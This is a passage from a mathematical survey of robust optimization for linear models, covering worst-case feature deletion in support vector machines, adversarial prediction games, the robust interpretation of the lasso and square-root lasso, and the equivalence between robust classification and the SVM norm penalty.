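&\xi_i\ge0,\quad \xi_i\ge1-y_i(x_i\cdot b)+Kz_i+\textstyle\sum_jv_{ij},\\
&v_{ij}\ge0,\quad z_i+v_{ij}\ge y_ib_jx_{ij}.
\end{aligned}$$

Every constraint is linear in the unknowns and the objective is a convex quadratic, so standard solvers find the global minimum. However, the problem has one extra variable for every feature of every example. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis avoid these variables with an iterative method. Each step finds the $K$ worst deletions for each example at the current weights by sorting, and uses them to build a linear lower bound on the total loss. It then minimizes the squared norm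 plus the largest of the bounds collected so far. The time and memory for a step grow linearly with the size of the data.

### What the deletion experiments found

In their first test, Globerson and Roweis used synthetic data with 20 features per example. The rule that generated the labels gave the first feature a weight of $5$ and each of the others a weight of $-2$. At test time, they deleted the first feature with a given probability. The support vector machine's error rose with that probability, while the error of the robust classifier with $K=1$ stayed roughly constant.

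For a more realistic test, Globerson and Roweis took 12 pairs of handwritten digits that a support vector machine finds hard to tell apart. They trained on 50 images of each digit and deleted up to 150 random pixels out of 784 from each test image. The robust classifier's error grew more slowly than the support vector machine's as more pixels were deleted. The best value of $K$ was smaller than the number of pixels deleted, as one would expect when the deletions are random and the classifier is trained against the worst ones. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 deletions, it was 25. Globerson and Roweis chose $K$ on held-out images with the same number of deletions as the test images, which gave them a good indication of how much damage to expect.

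On a public set of 4,601 emails with 57 features, again with 50 training examples, the robust classifier beat the support vector machine even with no features deleted. On emails from one author's mailbox, it did better with up to 20 features deleted. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

The chapter in *Dataset Shift* has the strongest result. The training set was 4,000 emails from one inbox, the test set was 7,500 emails from three other inboxes, and the vocabulary had 206,908 words. The robust classifier with $K=14$ labeled 86.63% of the test emails correctly, against 77.20% for the support vector machine. Tuning on separate data gave both methods the same $C$, so the difference comes from the deletion term. The test emails were unaltered but came from different inboxes, and a classifier that does not rely on a few words is likely to handle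 that change better.

### Why deletion is not a norm penalty

In the one-point formula, an attack of radius $\delta$ adds $\delta\|b\|_*$ to the error for every input, but the effect of deleting features depends on the input. For example, suppose the weights are $(3,1)$ and the three inputs of the small data set, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$, all have the label $+1$. With $K=1$, the worst deletion lowers the margin by $3$ on the first input, $1$ on the second and $0$ on the third, so the reduction is not a function of the weights alone.

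A slightly different adversary does produce a norm. If the adversary may change any $K$ features by up to $1$ each, whatever their values, so that words can appear as well as vanish, it can lower the margin on every example by the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights. This norm equals the maximum norm when $K=1$ and the sum of absolute values when $K$ is the number of features.

Since the deletion cost depends on the data, it cannot take over the job of the squared norm, and Globerson and Roweis keep both. If some weight vector classifies every training example correctly even after the worst deletion, then a large enough multiple of it has zero worst-case loss. The deletion term gives no reason to prefer one such multiple to another, or to choose a modest one. It also puts no price on a feature that is zero throughout the training set. The squared norm settles both matters in the usual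 way, and with $K=0$ the method is the ordinary support vector machine. (Xu and colleagues later derived a norm penalty for the support vector machine from an adversary of its own.)

Random deletion comes closer to a norm. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, consider worst-case deletion rare in practice and average the loss over random deletions instead. Suppose each feature vanishes with probability $q$, and dividing the survivors by $1-q$ keeps the average input unchanged. Bishop's calculation for random noise then applies, and the expected squared loss is the ordinary loss plus

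$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j b_j^2\sum_i x_{ij}^2.$$

This is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each feature, heavier for features with larger values. The penalty depends on the training inputs but not on the errors. On Amazon product reviews, averaging over random deletions cut the test error by up to 22%. The best deletion rates were around 80% to 90%, perhaps because few words in a review express an opinion.

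### Dense weights against deletion, sparse weights against small changes

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, argue that the squared norm is the wrong regularizer when an adversary can delete features. It allows one large weight if the others are small, and if one feature happens to equal the label, a support vector machine puts most of its weight on that feature. They limit the largest absolute weight instead, which forces the classifier to spread its weight over many features.

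Their adversary is also more general. Each feature $j$ has a value $v_j$, and the adversary may delete any set of features whose total value is at most $N$. The training problem requires a margin that grows with the total value of the remaining features, so the classifier should be more confident when less value is deleted. This is a linear program with one constraint for each combination of example and permitted deletion. The number of constraints can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the duality argument that Globerson and Roweis used reduces the program to a manageable size. The reduction is exact if every value is 0 or 1 and $N$ is a whole number, and otherwise it is an approximation with a bounded error.

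In a test designed to expose the difference, Dekel and Shamir generated 1,000 examples with 20 features that separated the two classes. They flipped 20% of the labels and added two exact copies of the resulting label as extra features. When they removed one copy at test time, both methods made no errors. When they removed both, the support vector machine's error rose to 0.477, which is close to guessing, while their method's was 0.22. No classifier could do much better than 0.20 without the copies. Their method had an advantage because they had given the two copies a value of 10 and the other features a value of 1, which built in information about where to expect the attack.

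Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, later ran larger tests with an adversary who deletes the most valuable features first. Their method matched that of Globerson and Roweis on breast cancer and spam data, and was clearly better on two collections of handwritten digits. They attribute the difference to redundancy. Neighboring pixels carry much the same information, so a classifier loses little by spreading its weight over them, while the smaller data sets had fewer redundant features.

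The advice to spread weight conflicts with the lasso, which sets many weights to zero. Which is safer depends on the attack. Suppose that in a typical positive example the first feature is $1$ and 99 others are $0.1$. A sparse classifier with a weight of $2$ on the first feature only and a dense classifier with a weight of about $0.183$ on all 100 features both give this example a score of $2$. Deleting the first feature lowers the sparse classifier's score to $0$ but the dense classifier's score only to about $1.82$. If the adversary instead lowers every feature by $0.1$, the sparse classifier's score falls to $1.8$ and the dense classifier's score falls to about $0.17$.

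The small changes hurt the dense classifier more because it needs many weak features to reach the same score, and its weights add up to about $18.3$ instead of $2$.

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) draws the same conclusion from the dual norms and examines it on spam and on malware hidden in PDF files. It recommends penalizing the largest weight against attacks on few features, and the sum of absolute weights against attacks on all features. Sparse classifiers need less computation and are easier to inspect, so a designer may want to keep some sparsity. The paper therefore proposes an "octagonal" penalty, a weighted average of the two norms whose unit ball in two dimensions is an octagon. This penalty gives up some sparsity for security, but a designer still has to know which attack to expect in order to set the balance.

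### Other transformations, and who moves first

Deletion is one of many changes that don't change the true label. For example, a digit shifted by a pixel or rotated by a few degrees is still that digit. *Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson, Roweis and Smola, 2007) extended the method to any set of transformations for which an algorithm can find the worst one. The learner minimizes the loss on the worst transformed version of each training example. For a linear classifier and a convex loss, this problem is convex whatever the shape of the set of transformed examples, even if the transformations are nonlinear, because a maximum of convex functions is convex.

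One of their extensions lets the adversary multiply features by a factor between a set minimum and maximum instead of deleting them. The adversary shrinks the features that support the correct label and enlarges those that oppose it. On a spam task, according to the chapter in *Dataset Shift*, this extension did better than both plain deletion and the support vector machine.

In all these methods the adversary wants exactly what the learner wants to avoid. Real opponents can have other goals, as the 2004 game already allowed. A spammer cares about delivery and the cost of rewriting a message, but not about whether the filter blocks someone's newsletter. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) and *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) study games in which the two players have separate cost functions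 and move at the same time. They identify conditions under which there is exactly one Nash equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because, if there are several equilibria and each player aims at a different one, the resulting pair of moves may not be an equilibrium.

A game between a filter and a spammer may have no equilibrium. If the filter can check for only one of two words and the spammer has to use one of them, one player can always do better by switching, so there is no equilibrium unless the players choose at random. A standard theorem in game theory guarantees at least one equilibrium if each player picks from a closed, bounded and convex set and has a continuous loss that is convex in that player's own choice.

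A simple example has one spam message with a single feature equal to $1$. The designer picks a weight $b$ and the spammer shifts the feature by $d$. The designer minimizes $-b(1+d)+\tfrac12b^2$ and the spammer minimizes $b(1+d)+\tfrac12d^2$, where the quadratic terms penalize large choices. The designer's best reply to $d$ is $b=1+d$, and the spammer's best reply to $b$ is $d=-b$. The only equilibrium is $b=\tfrac12$, $d=-\tfrac12$. If the designer starts with $b=1$, the best weight when there is no attack, and the players take turns making their best replies, they never reach the equilibrium. The weight alternates between $1$ and $0$, much as the repeated spam game did.

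In Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 paper *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, the learner commits to a model first, and the data generator sees it and responds. In the small example, a designer who knows that the reply will be $d=-b$ minimizes $-b(1-b)+\tfrac12b^2$ and chooses $b=\tfrac13$. The weight is smaller than at the equilibrium, and the designer's cost is lower, at $-\tfrac16$ instead of $-\tfrac18$.

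Worst-case training is the special case in which the second player's gain is the learner's loss. A solution exists under weaker conditions than in a simultaneous game, since the learner only has to minimize one function of the weights. For example, a solution exists if the second player always has a single best reply that varies continuously with the weights, and the learner's cost grows without limit as the weights do. Finding the solution can be much harder, because one optimization problem is nested inside another and the combined problem is generally not convex. The model also assumes that the attacker knows the filter completely, which is pessimistic for email because providers do not publish their filters.

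## 2008: the lasso as protection against noisy features

El Ghaoui and Lebret gave the adversary one budget for the whole data matrix, and the robust weights were ridge weights, which shrink together. In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu and colleagues give each feature its own budget, and some weights become exactly zero. Separate budgets suit data in which each feature comes from its own instrument or preprocessing step and the modeler knows roughly how large each one's errors are.

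### One noise bound per column

Let $a_j$ be the $j$-th column of the input matrix $X$, which lists the values of feature $j$ over all $n$ examples. The adversary may add to it any vector $\delta_j$ with $\|\delta_j\|_2\le c_j$, and may use up the bounds of all columns at once. Then for every $b$,

$$\max_{\|\delta_j\|_2\le c_j}\|y-(X+\Delta)b\|_2=\|y-Xb\|_2+\sum_j c_j|b_j| .$$

For the proof, write $r=y-Xb$. The noise changes the residual to $r-\sum_j b_j\delta_j$, and the triangle inequality gives

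$$\Big\|r-\sum_j b_j\delta_j\Big\|_2\le\|r\|_2+\sum_j|b_j|\,\|\delta_j\|_2\le\|r\|_2+\sum_j c_j|b_j| .$$

To reach this bound, the adversary lines up every column's noise with the residual. Let $u=r/\|r\|_2$, or any unit vector if $r=0$, and set

$$\delta_j^\star=-c_j\operatorname{sign}(b_j)\,u .$$

Each $\delta_j^\star$ has length at most $c_j$, and the new residual is $r+\big(\sum_j c_j|b_j|\big)u$. Both terms point along $u$, so their lengths add up to the right-hand side.

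Under the Frobenius bound, the adversary changes features with larger weights more. Here it changes every feature with a nonzero weight by the full amount allowed for that feature.

Minimizing the right-hand side over $b$ is a convex problem. If all columns have the same bound $c$, it is the square-root lasso. If the bounds differ, noisier features get a heavier penalty, and a feature known exactly has $c_j=0$ and no penalty. Statisticians usually rescale all features to the same length before running the lasso, which in robust terms assumes that the noise is the same fraction of each column's length.

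The proof uses only the triangle inequality and a unit vector along the residual, so it works for any norm of the residual, as long as the same norm measures the noise in each column. For example, if the loss is the sum of absolute errors, $c_j$ limits the sum of the absolute changes in column $j$, and the penalty is again $\sum_j c_j|b_j|$.

### From the square-root lasso to the lasso

On the small data set both columns have length $1$, so with $c=0.5$ the noise can be half as large as the feature itself. Suppose first that $b_2=0$. The objective is then

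$$\sqrt{(3-b_1)^2+5}+0.5\,|b_1| ,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $(3-b_1)^2=5/3$, so $b_1\approx1.71$. The residual is about $(1.29,\,1,\,2)$, with length $2.58$. A small positive weight on the second feature would shorten the residual at a rate of $1/2.58\approx0.39$ per unit of weight, but would add $0.5$ per unit to the penalty. A negative weight would increase both terms. The solution is therefore $(1.71,\,0)$, with a worst-case residual norm of $3.44$. The least-squares weights $(3,1)$ have a worst-case residual norm of $4$.

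The lasso gives the same weights at $\lambda=2c\|r\|_2\approx2.58$. Tian, Loftus and Taylor (2015), in *Selective inference with unknown variance via the square-root LASSO*, derive a formula for the length of the residual that does not require the weights, only the set of features in use and their signs. If the $k$ features in use have columns of length $1$ at right angles to each other, then

$$\|r\|_2^2=\frac{\|y_\perp\|_2^2}{1-c^2k},$$

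where $y_\perp$ is the part of the outputs that these features cannot fit. On the small data set, this is $5/(1-0.25)\approx6.67$, the square of $2.58$. The denominator has to be positive, so with $c=0.5$ and such columns, a model that does not fit the data exactly can use at most three features, whatever the outputs are.

The square-root lasso and the lasso behave differently when the scale of the outputs changes. If all three outputs of the small data set double, the square-root lasso with $c=0.5$ doubles its weights to $(3.42,\,0)$. The lasso with $\lambda$ fixed at $2.58$ gives $(4.71,\,0.71)$, so the second feature's weight is no longer zero. In the robust problem, $c$ limits errors in the inputs, which don't depend on the units of the outputs, so $c$ can stay the same.

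Statisticians had a different reason to want this property. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang (2010), in *Square-Root Lasso*, consider outputs with random noise of unknown size. Suppose no feature matters, so the outputs are pure noise $\varepsilon$. The square-root lasso correctly sets every weight to zero if $|a_j\cdot\varepsilon|\le c\|\varepsilon\|_2$ for every column $a_j$. Multiplying the noise by ten multiplies both sides by ten, so the right $c$ does not depend on the noise level. For the lasso, the condition is $|a_j\cdot\varepsilon|\le\lambda/2$, so choosing a good $\lambda$ requires knowing the noise level, which is hard to estimate when there are more features than examples.

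The drawback, according to Berk, Brugiapaglia and Hoheisel (2023) in *Square Root LASSO*, is that the solution is more sensitive to the choice of $c$ than the lasso's is to $\lambda$. On the small data set, raising $c$ from $0.5$ to $0.6$ lowers the first weight by $0.39$, while raising it from $0.7$ to $0.8$ lowers it by $0.79$, almost to zero. The lasso's first weight falls at a constant rate as $\lambda$ grows.

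### Why some weights are zero

Xu and colleagues use the robust problem to explain why the lasso sets some weights to zero. Roughly, a feature gets zero weight if some allowed change to its column would make it irrelevant. More precisely, let $I$ be a set of features, and let $\tilde X$ be a matrix obtained from $X$ by changing the columns outside $I$ within their bounds. Suppose that some weight vector $b^\star$ that uses only features in $I$ is optimal when the adversary can disturb only the columns of $\tilde X$ in $I$. Then $b^\star$ is also optimal for the original problem, in which the adversary can disturb every column of $X$.

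The proof compares the worst-case losses under the two adversaries. At $b^\star$ the losses are equal, because changing columns outside $I$ has no effect when their weights are zero. At any other weight vector, the loss under the original adversary is at least as large, since that adversary can produce every matrix the restricted one can. So $b^\star$, which is optimal against the restricted adversary, is also optimal against the original one.

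On the small data set, let $I$ contain only the first feature. The second column is $(0,1,0)$, and the residual at the solution is $r = (1.29,\,1,\,2)$. Changing the column to about $(-0.19,\,0.85,\,-0.30)$ makes it orthogonal to $r$, so adding it to the model would not reduce the error. This change has length $0.39$, within the bound of $0.5$. Noise of that size could account for the whole apparent effect of the second feature, and the robust solution gives it zero weight. The smallest change that makes the first column orthogonal to $r$ has length exactly $0.5$. In general, the smallest such change to column $j$ has length $|a_j\cdot r|/\|r\|_2$. At the solution, this length equals $c$ for every feature in use and is at most $c$ for the others.

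That condition depends on the solution, but Xu and colleagues also give one that can be checked beforehand. A feature outside $I$ gets zero weight if the projection of its column onto the span of $y$ and the columns in $I$ has length at most $c$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the small data set, the projection of the second column has length $1/\sqrt5\approx0.447$, but the second weight is already zero from $c=1/\sqrt6\approx0.408$ on.

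The conference version of the paper adds more cases. A column shorter than its own noise bound gets zero weight, since the adversary could erase it completely. Features that are nearly linearly dependent can also lose a member. Suppose that some combination of columns with coefficients $w_i$, not all zero, satisfies

$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in I} w_ia_i\Big\|_2\le\min_{\sigma_i=\pm1}\Big|\sum_{i\in I}\sigma_ic_iw_i\Big| .$$

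Then some optimal solution gives zero weight to at least one feature in $I$. Moving the weights along $w$ in one of the two directions lowers the penalty by at least as much as it can raise the residual norm, and the move can continue until one of the weights reaches zero. For two features with equal bounds $c$, the condition holds if $\|a_1-2a_2\|_2\le c$, so one of them can be dropped if one is roughly double the other. For two near-copies of the same size, with $w=(1,-1)$, the right-hand side is zero and only exact copies qualify. If there are more features than examples, the columns are linearly dependent and the left-hand side is zero for some nonzero $w$. Repeating the argument shows that the problem studied by Xu and colleagues has an optimal solution with at most $n$ nonzero weights.

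The usual explanation of the zeros is geometric and concerns the weights rather than the data. The lasso is equivalent to minimizing the squared error subject to a limit $s$ on $\sum_j|b_j|$. With two features, the permitted weights form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes. The contours of the squared error are ellipses centered on the least-squares weights, and the smallest one that reaches the diamond often touches it at a corner, where one weight is zero. On the small data set, the contours are circles around $(3,1)$, and for $s=1.71$ the nearest point of the diamond is the corner $(1.71,\,0)$. For ridge regression, the permitted region is a disk, which has no corners.

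Both explanations lead to the same solutions, but the robust one ties the zeros to the physical assumption that each feature has its own noise bound. Under a shared Frobenius bound, an adversary facing the weights $(b_1,0)$ perturbs only the first feature, because changing an unused feature has no effect. If the modeler then gives the second feature a tiny weight, the worst-case penalty grows only with the square of that weight, while the fit improves in proportion to the weight itself. Giving the feature some weight therefore always helps, unless it cannot improve the fit. With separate bounds, the adversary can also perturb the second feature up to its own bound, so the penalty grows in proportion to the weight from the start, which can keep the weight at zero.

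Bertsimas and Copenhaver raise the objection that this builds the lasso's penalty into the uncertainty set, and reply that the number of nonzero weights leads to the same set. Their alternative definition allows every change $\Delta$ that, for all weights between $-1$ and $1$, moves the vector of predictions by at most $c$ times the number of nonzero weights. Putting a weight of 1 on a single feature shows that no column of $\Delta$ can be longer than $c$, and the triangle inequality shows that every $\Delta$ with columns no longer than $c$ is allowed. This definition doesn't use the sum of absolute weights, but it still assumes that an adversary's power depends on how many features the model uses.

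Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, describes the robust solution as relying only on the most stable features. This is misleading when every feature has the same noise bound. In the small data set, the two features are equally noisy, and the second drops out because it has a weaker effect on the outputs.

The paper also contains a new proof that the lasso's predictions approach those of the best linear model as the sample grows, and a proof that the lasso's sparsity makes it unstable when one example is removed.

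### Noise shared among columns

Separate bounds let every column be at its worst at the same time, which can be too pessimistic. Xu and colleagues therefore allow joint limits on the lengths of the column noise. Let $t_j=\|\delta_j\|$, and let $\mathcal Z$ be the set of permitted lists $(t_1,\dots,t_p)$, defined by convex constraints. The adversary's problem splits into two steps. For fixed lengths, the theorem for separate bounds gives $\|r\|+\sum_j t_j|b_j|$. It remains to choose the lengths, so the worst case is

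$$\|r\|+\max_{t\in\mathcal Z}\ \sum_j t_j|b_j| .$$

The maximization has a linear objective over a convex set. Under a mild condition on $\mathcal Z$, duality turns it into a minimization that can be combined with the one over $b$, much as in Globerson and Roweis's treatment of deleted features. The resulting problem is again convex. If the constraints on the lengths are linear, the penalty adds only linear terms and linear constraints.

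In the most useful case, a norm of the list of lengths is at most $\ell$, and the penalty is $\ell$ times the dual norm of the weights. The norm used within each column therefore determines the loss, and the norm used across columns determines the penalty. With Euclidean noise in each column and $\ell=0.5$, the small data set gives the following.

| Limit on the column noise | Penalty | Robust weights |
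|---|---|---|
| Longest column noise at most 0.5 | 0.5 × sum of absolute weights | (1.71, 0) |
| Square root of the summed squared lengths at most 0.5 | 0.5 × Euclidean norm | (1.90, 0.63) |
| Sum of the lengths at most 0.5 | 0.5 × largest absolute weight | (1.85, 1) |

The middle row uses El Ghaoui and Lebret's Frobenius bound. In the last row, the adversary's best choice is to put all its noise on the first feature, and the second weight keeps its least-squares value.

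Another joint limit allows noise in only a few columns, though the modeler does not know which. In *The Trimmed Lasso*, Bertsimas, Copenhaver and Mazumder (2017) let an adversary disturb at most $k$ columns, each by at most $\mu$. The penalty is $\mu$ times the sum of the $k$ largest absolute weights, the same form as for the adversary who could change any few features of an example. They also examine the optimistic version of the problem, in which the modeler chooses the noise to improve the fit. With an extra penalty term, the same uncertainty set then leads to the trimmed lasso, which penalizes all weights except the $k$ largest.

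Suppose one disturbance has a bound for each column and another has a Frobenius bound. Both do the most damage when they align with the residual, so their effects add, and the penalty is a sum of absolute weights plus the Euclidean norm of the weights. Bertsimas and Copenhaver interpret the elastic net, a popular mixture of the lasso and ridge regression, as protection against these two kinds of noise.

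### Choosing the noise bound

Under the theorem, $c_j$ bounds the noise in column $j$, but the theorem doesn't say how to choose it. If the noise is unbounded, as Gaussian noise is, no finite bound covers every case. Xu and colleagues then look for the smallest $t$ such that the residual norm stays below $t$ with a chosen probability $1-\eta$. A simple way to get such a guarantee is to choose each $c_j$ so that the noise in column $j$ exceeds it with probability at most $\eta/p$. All $p$ columns then stay within their bounds with probability at least $1-\eta$, and when they do, the residual norm is at most the worst-case value.

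If the modeler knows the noise distribution, they can find $c_j$ quickly by sampling and bisection search. If they know only the mean and covariance, they can use a semidefinite program to compute the largest probability that any distribution with those moments could assign to noise longer than $c_j$. When the mean is zero, this probability is the total variance of the column's noise divided by $c_j^2$, or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1.

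With 100 examples, 10 features and independent errors of standard deviation $0.01$ in every entry, the noise in a column typically has length $0.1$. For $\eta=0.05$, each column may exceed its bound $c_j$ with probability $0.005$. If the errors are Gaussian, $c_j\approx0.118$ is enough. If only the mean and covariance are known, the bound has to be $1.41$, twelve times as large, because the noise could be zero most of the time and very large on rare occasions.

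A bound that reflects measurement error also differs from one that statisticians would choose to filter out noise in the outputs. For features whose average squared value is $1$, Belloni and colleagues recommend a penalty that corresponds to

$$c=1.1\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{0.05}{2p}\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With 1,000 features this is about $4.46$, whatever the number of examples. The length of a column grows with the square root of $n$, so at 1,000 examples this $c$ protects against input errors of about 14% of a feature's typical size, and at 100,000 examples against errors of only 1.4%. If the inputs really contain errors of 10%, protecting against them at 100,000 examples takes $c\approx31.6$, seven times the recommended value.

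## 2009: the support vector machine as a robust classifier

The robust form of the lasso limits the noise in each feature across all examples. Researchers working on robust classification in the early 2000s instead limited the noise in each class or each example, and most of them also kept the support vector machine's norm penalty. In 2009, Xu and colleagues published a proof that the norm penalty itself protects against noise, provided that the limit applies to the total noise across all examples.

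### Noise bounded for each class or each example

Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002), in *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, assume that the designer knows the mean and covariance matrix of each class and nothing else about the data. The adversary may choose any distributions with those means and covariances. Let $\kappa$ be the distance from a class mean to the decision boundary, in standard deviations of the class's scores. If the mean is on the correct side, a version of Chebyshev's inequality gives a largest possible error rate of $1/(1+\kappa^2)$. Minimizing this rate for both classes leads to the problem

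$$\min_b\ \sqrt{b^\top\Sigma_+b}+\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma_-b}\quad\text{subject to}\quad b\cdot(\mu_+-\mu_-)=1,$$

where $\mu_\pm$ and $\Sigma_\pm$ are the means and covariances of the two classes. This is a second-order cone program, and its minimum value is $1/\kappa$. For one feature with class means $2$ and $-2$ and standard deviations of $1$, the solution has $\kappa=2$ and guarantees an error of at most 20%. If the classes were Gaussian, the error would be 2.3%.

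The guarantee was also far below the measured accuracy on real data. *Minimax Probability Machine*, an earlier conference paper by Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, reported that the linear classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 31.2% on a diabetes data set and reached 73.8% on test data. A linear support vector machine reached 70.1%.

This method has no norm penalty, but one appears when the covariances are uncertain. In the lecture slides *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*, El Ghaoui (2002) lets each covariance matrix be wrong by up to $\rho$ in norm. The robust classifier then solves the original problem with $\rho$ added to the diagonal of each matrix, so each square root becomes $\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma b+\rho\|b\|_2^2}$. Errors in the means weaken the guarantee but do not change the classifier.

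Noise can also belong to single examples. In 2004, Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola, in *A Second Order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, considered examples with missing features. They fit a Gaussian model to the data, which gives each incomplete example a mean $\bar x_i$ and a covariance $\Sigma_i$, and they require the classifier to reach its margin with a chosen probability $q$. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, extend this to every distribution with the given mean and covariance. In both cases the constraint for example $i$ is

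$$y_i(\bar x_i\cdot b)\ \ge\ 1-\xi_i+\gamma\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma_ib},\qquad \xi_i\ge0,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the loss. For $q=0.95$, the factor $\gamma$ is $1.64$ under Gaussian noise. If only the mean and covariance are known, it is $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}\approx4.36$. An adversary who could move the input anywhere within an ellipsoid of radius $\gamma$ would impose the same constraint. If the ellipsoid is a ball of radius $\delta$, the smallest permitted $\xi_i$ is the worst-case hinge loss from the one-point formula.

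The objective is still $\tfrac12\|b\|_2^2+C\sum_i\xi_i$, as in an ordinary support vector machine. (The 2004 paper instead caps $\|b\|_2$ at a constant $W$, which gives the same solutions for a suitable $W$.) The penalty $\tfrac12\|b\|_2^2$ remains partly because most earlier robust classifiers, as Ginodi (2010) notes in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, started from a support vector machine that already had a penalty and changed only its loss.

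The penalty was also needed. An example with no missing features has $\Sigma_i=0$, so its constraint contains no noise term. And as with feature deletion, a worst-case hinge loss of zero does not determine how large the weights should be.

For separable data, the penalty already had a robust interpretation. If every input may move by up to $\rho$ in the Euclidean norm, the weights $b$ still separate the classes when $y_i(x_i\cdot b)\ge\rho\|b\|_2$ for every $i$. If $b$ is scaled so that the smallest of these products is $1$, the largest tolerable radius is $\rho=1/\|b\|_2$. Minimizing the norm therefore finds the classifier that tolerates the most noise, which is how El Ghaoui explains the support vector machine without a hinge loss. If the bound applies to each feature separately, the same argument leads to minimizing the sum of absolute weights instead. Training determines the noise radius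 here, whereas Xu and colleagues, who use the hinge loss and allow non-separable data, assume it in advance.

### One budget for all examples

The adversary in their theorem starts from a set $\mathcal N_0$ of changes to a single input. The set contains the zero change, and for every $b$ the largest inner product

$$\sigma(b)=\sup_{d\in\mathcal N_0} d\cdot b$$

is finite and equal to $\sigma(-b)$. Norm balls and ellipsoids centered at zero qualify. Xu and colleagues then define two sets of changes $(d_1,\dots,d_n)$ to the whole sample. In the smaller one, $\mathcal N^-$, the adversary picks one example, changes it by any element of $\mathcal N_0$ and leaves the others alone. In the larger one, $\mathcal N^+$, the adversary divides the budget into shares $\alpha_i\ge0$ that add up to $1$ and changes each example by $\alpha_i$ times an element of $\mathcal N_0$. A set that contains $\mathcal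 N^-$ and lies within $\mathcal N^+$ is a *sublinear aggregated uncertainty set*.

For example, let $\mathcal N_0$ be a ball of radius $c$. The shared budget $\sum_i\|d_i\|\le c$ is then the set $\mathcal N^+$. The condition $\sum_i\sqrt{c\,\|d_i\|}\le c$ gives a smaller set, which allows less total change when the change is spread over several examples. With two examples, one feature and $c=1$, each possible attack is a point in the plane. $\mathcal N^-$ is a cross along the axes, and $\mathcal N^+$ is the diamond around it. A per-example budget of $1$ gives the square around the diamond, which is too large to qualify.

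The theorem assumes that the data are non-separable, so for every $b$ some example has $y_i(x_i\cdot b)\le0$. Then for every $b$ and every sublinear aggregated uncertainty set $\mathcal N$,

$$\sup_{(d_1,\dots,d_n)\in\mathcal N}\ \sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i((x_i+d_i)\cdot b)\big)=\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(x_i\cdot b)\big)+\sigma(b).$$

Let $m_i=y_i(x_i\cdot b)$. The first step of the proof bounds how much the adversary can raise the total loss with perturbations from $\mathcal N^+$. A change $\alpha_id_i$ with $d_i\in\mathcal N_0$ lowers $m_i$ by at most $\alpha_i\sigma(b)$. Since $\max(0,u+v)\le\max(0,u)+v$ for $v\ge0$, the loss on example $i$ rises by at most $\alpha_i\sigma(b)$. The $\alpha_i$ sum to $1$, so the total loss rises by at most $\sigma(b)$.

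The second step shows that the adversary can get arbitrarily close to this bound with $\mathcal N^-$. Some example $t$ has $m_t\le0$, so its loss is $1-m_t$, which rises one for one as $m_t$ falls. Using the whole budget on this example raises the total loss by $\sigma(b)$. Every set between $\mathcal N^-$ and $\mathcal N^+$ therefore has the same worst case.

If $\mathcal N_0$ is a ball of radius $c$, then $\sigma(b)=c\|b\|_*$. The worst-case hinge loss under a shared budget is therefore exactly the ordinary hinge loss plus $c$ times the dual norm of the weights, and minimizing it gives a support vector machine with a norm penalty. The equivalence also holds for models with a constant term, which the adversary cannot affect. Xu and colleagues credit Bertsimas and Fertis with finding the linear case independently in 2008.

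The budget must limit the sum of the distances. A budget could instead limit the square root of the sum of their squares, as the Frobenius bound does in regression. Then, if $k$ examples have $m_i\le1$ and the others are far outside the margin, the adversary spreads the change evenly over the $k$ examples and increases the total hinge loss by $\sqrt k\,c\|b\|_2$. Because $k$ depends on the weights, no fixed penalty gives the same result.

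The theorem also covers noise that is larger in some directions than in others. If $\mathcal N_0$ is the ellipsoid $d^\top S^{-1}d\le c^2$, the penalty is $c\sqrt{b^\top Sb}$. Rescaling the features before training therefore amounts to an assumption about the noise, as it does for the lasso.

### Why some example must already have a loss

The hinge loss is flat for examples beyond the margin, so the adversary must use some of its budget to move such an example to the margin before the loss increases. The absolute error in regression has no flat part, so the equivalence for regression needs no such condition.

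Suppose a model has one feature and no constant term, with positive examples at $2$ and $-1$ and a negative example at $-2$. No weight classifies all three correctly, though a constant term would make them separable, with a threshold at $-1.5$. At $b=0.5$, the products $m_i$ are $1$, $-0.5$ and $1$, and the hinge loss is $1.5$. Moving the example at $-1$ to $-1.5$ uses the shared budget of $0.5$ and raises the loss by $0.25$, which equals the penalty $0.5\times0.5$.

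If the data contain only the examples at $2$ and $-2$, with $b=1$, both have $m_i=2$. The same budget can lower one of these values to $1.5$, which is still beyond the margin, so the worst-case loss is zero although the penalty is $0.5$. The penalized loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the first step of the proof does not use non-separability.

The second step needs only one example with $m_i\le1$, which is a weaker condition than the theorem assumes. For separable data, the two sides can therefore differ only at weights that put every example strictly beyond the margin. Let $\rho$ be the largest noise radius at which the classes remain separable. If $c<\rho$, some weights have zero worst-case loss, and so do all larger multiples of them. In the two-example data with $c=0.5$, every weight from $2/3$ upward is optimal for the adversarial problem, while the only solution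 to the penalized problem is $0.5$.

If $c>\rho$, the two problems have the same solutions even though the data are separable. To see this, take weights at which the smallest $m_i$ is some $m>1$. The adversary's best attack is on that example, and the worst-case loss is $1-m+c\|b\|_*$. Dividing the weights by $m$ lowers it by

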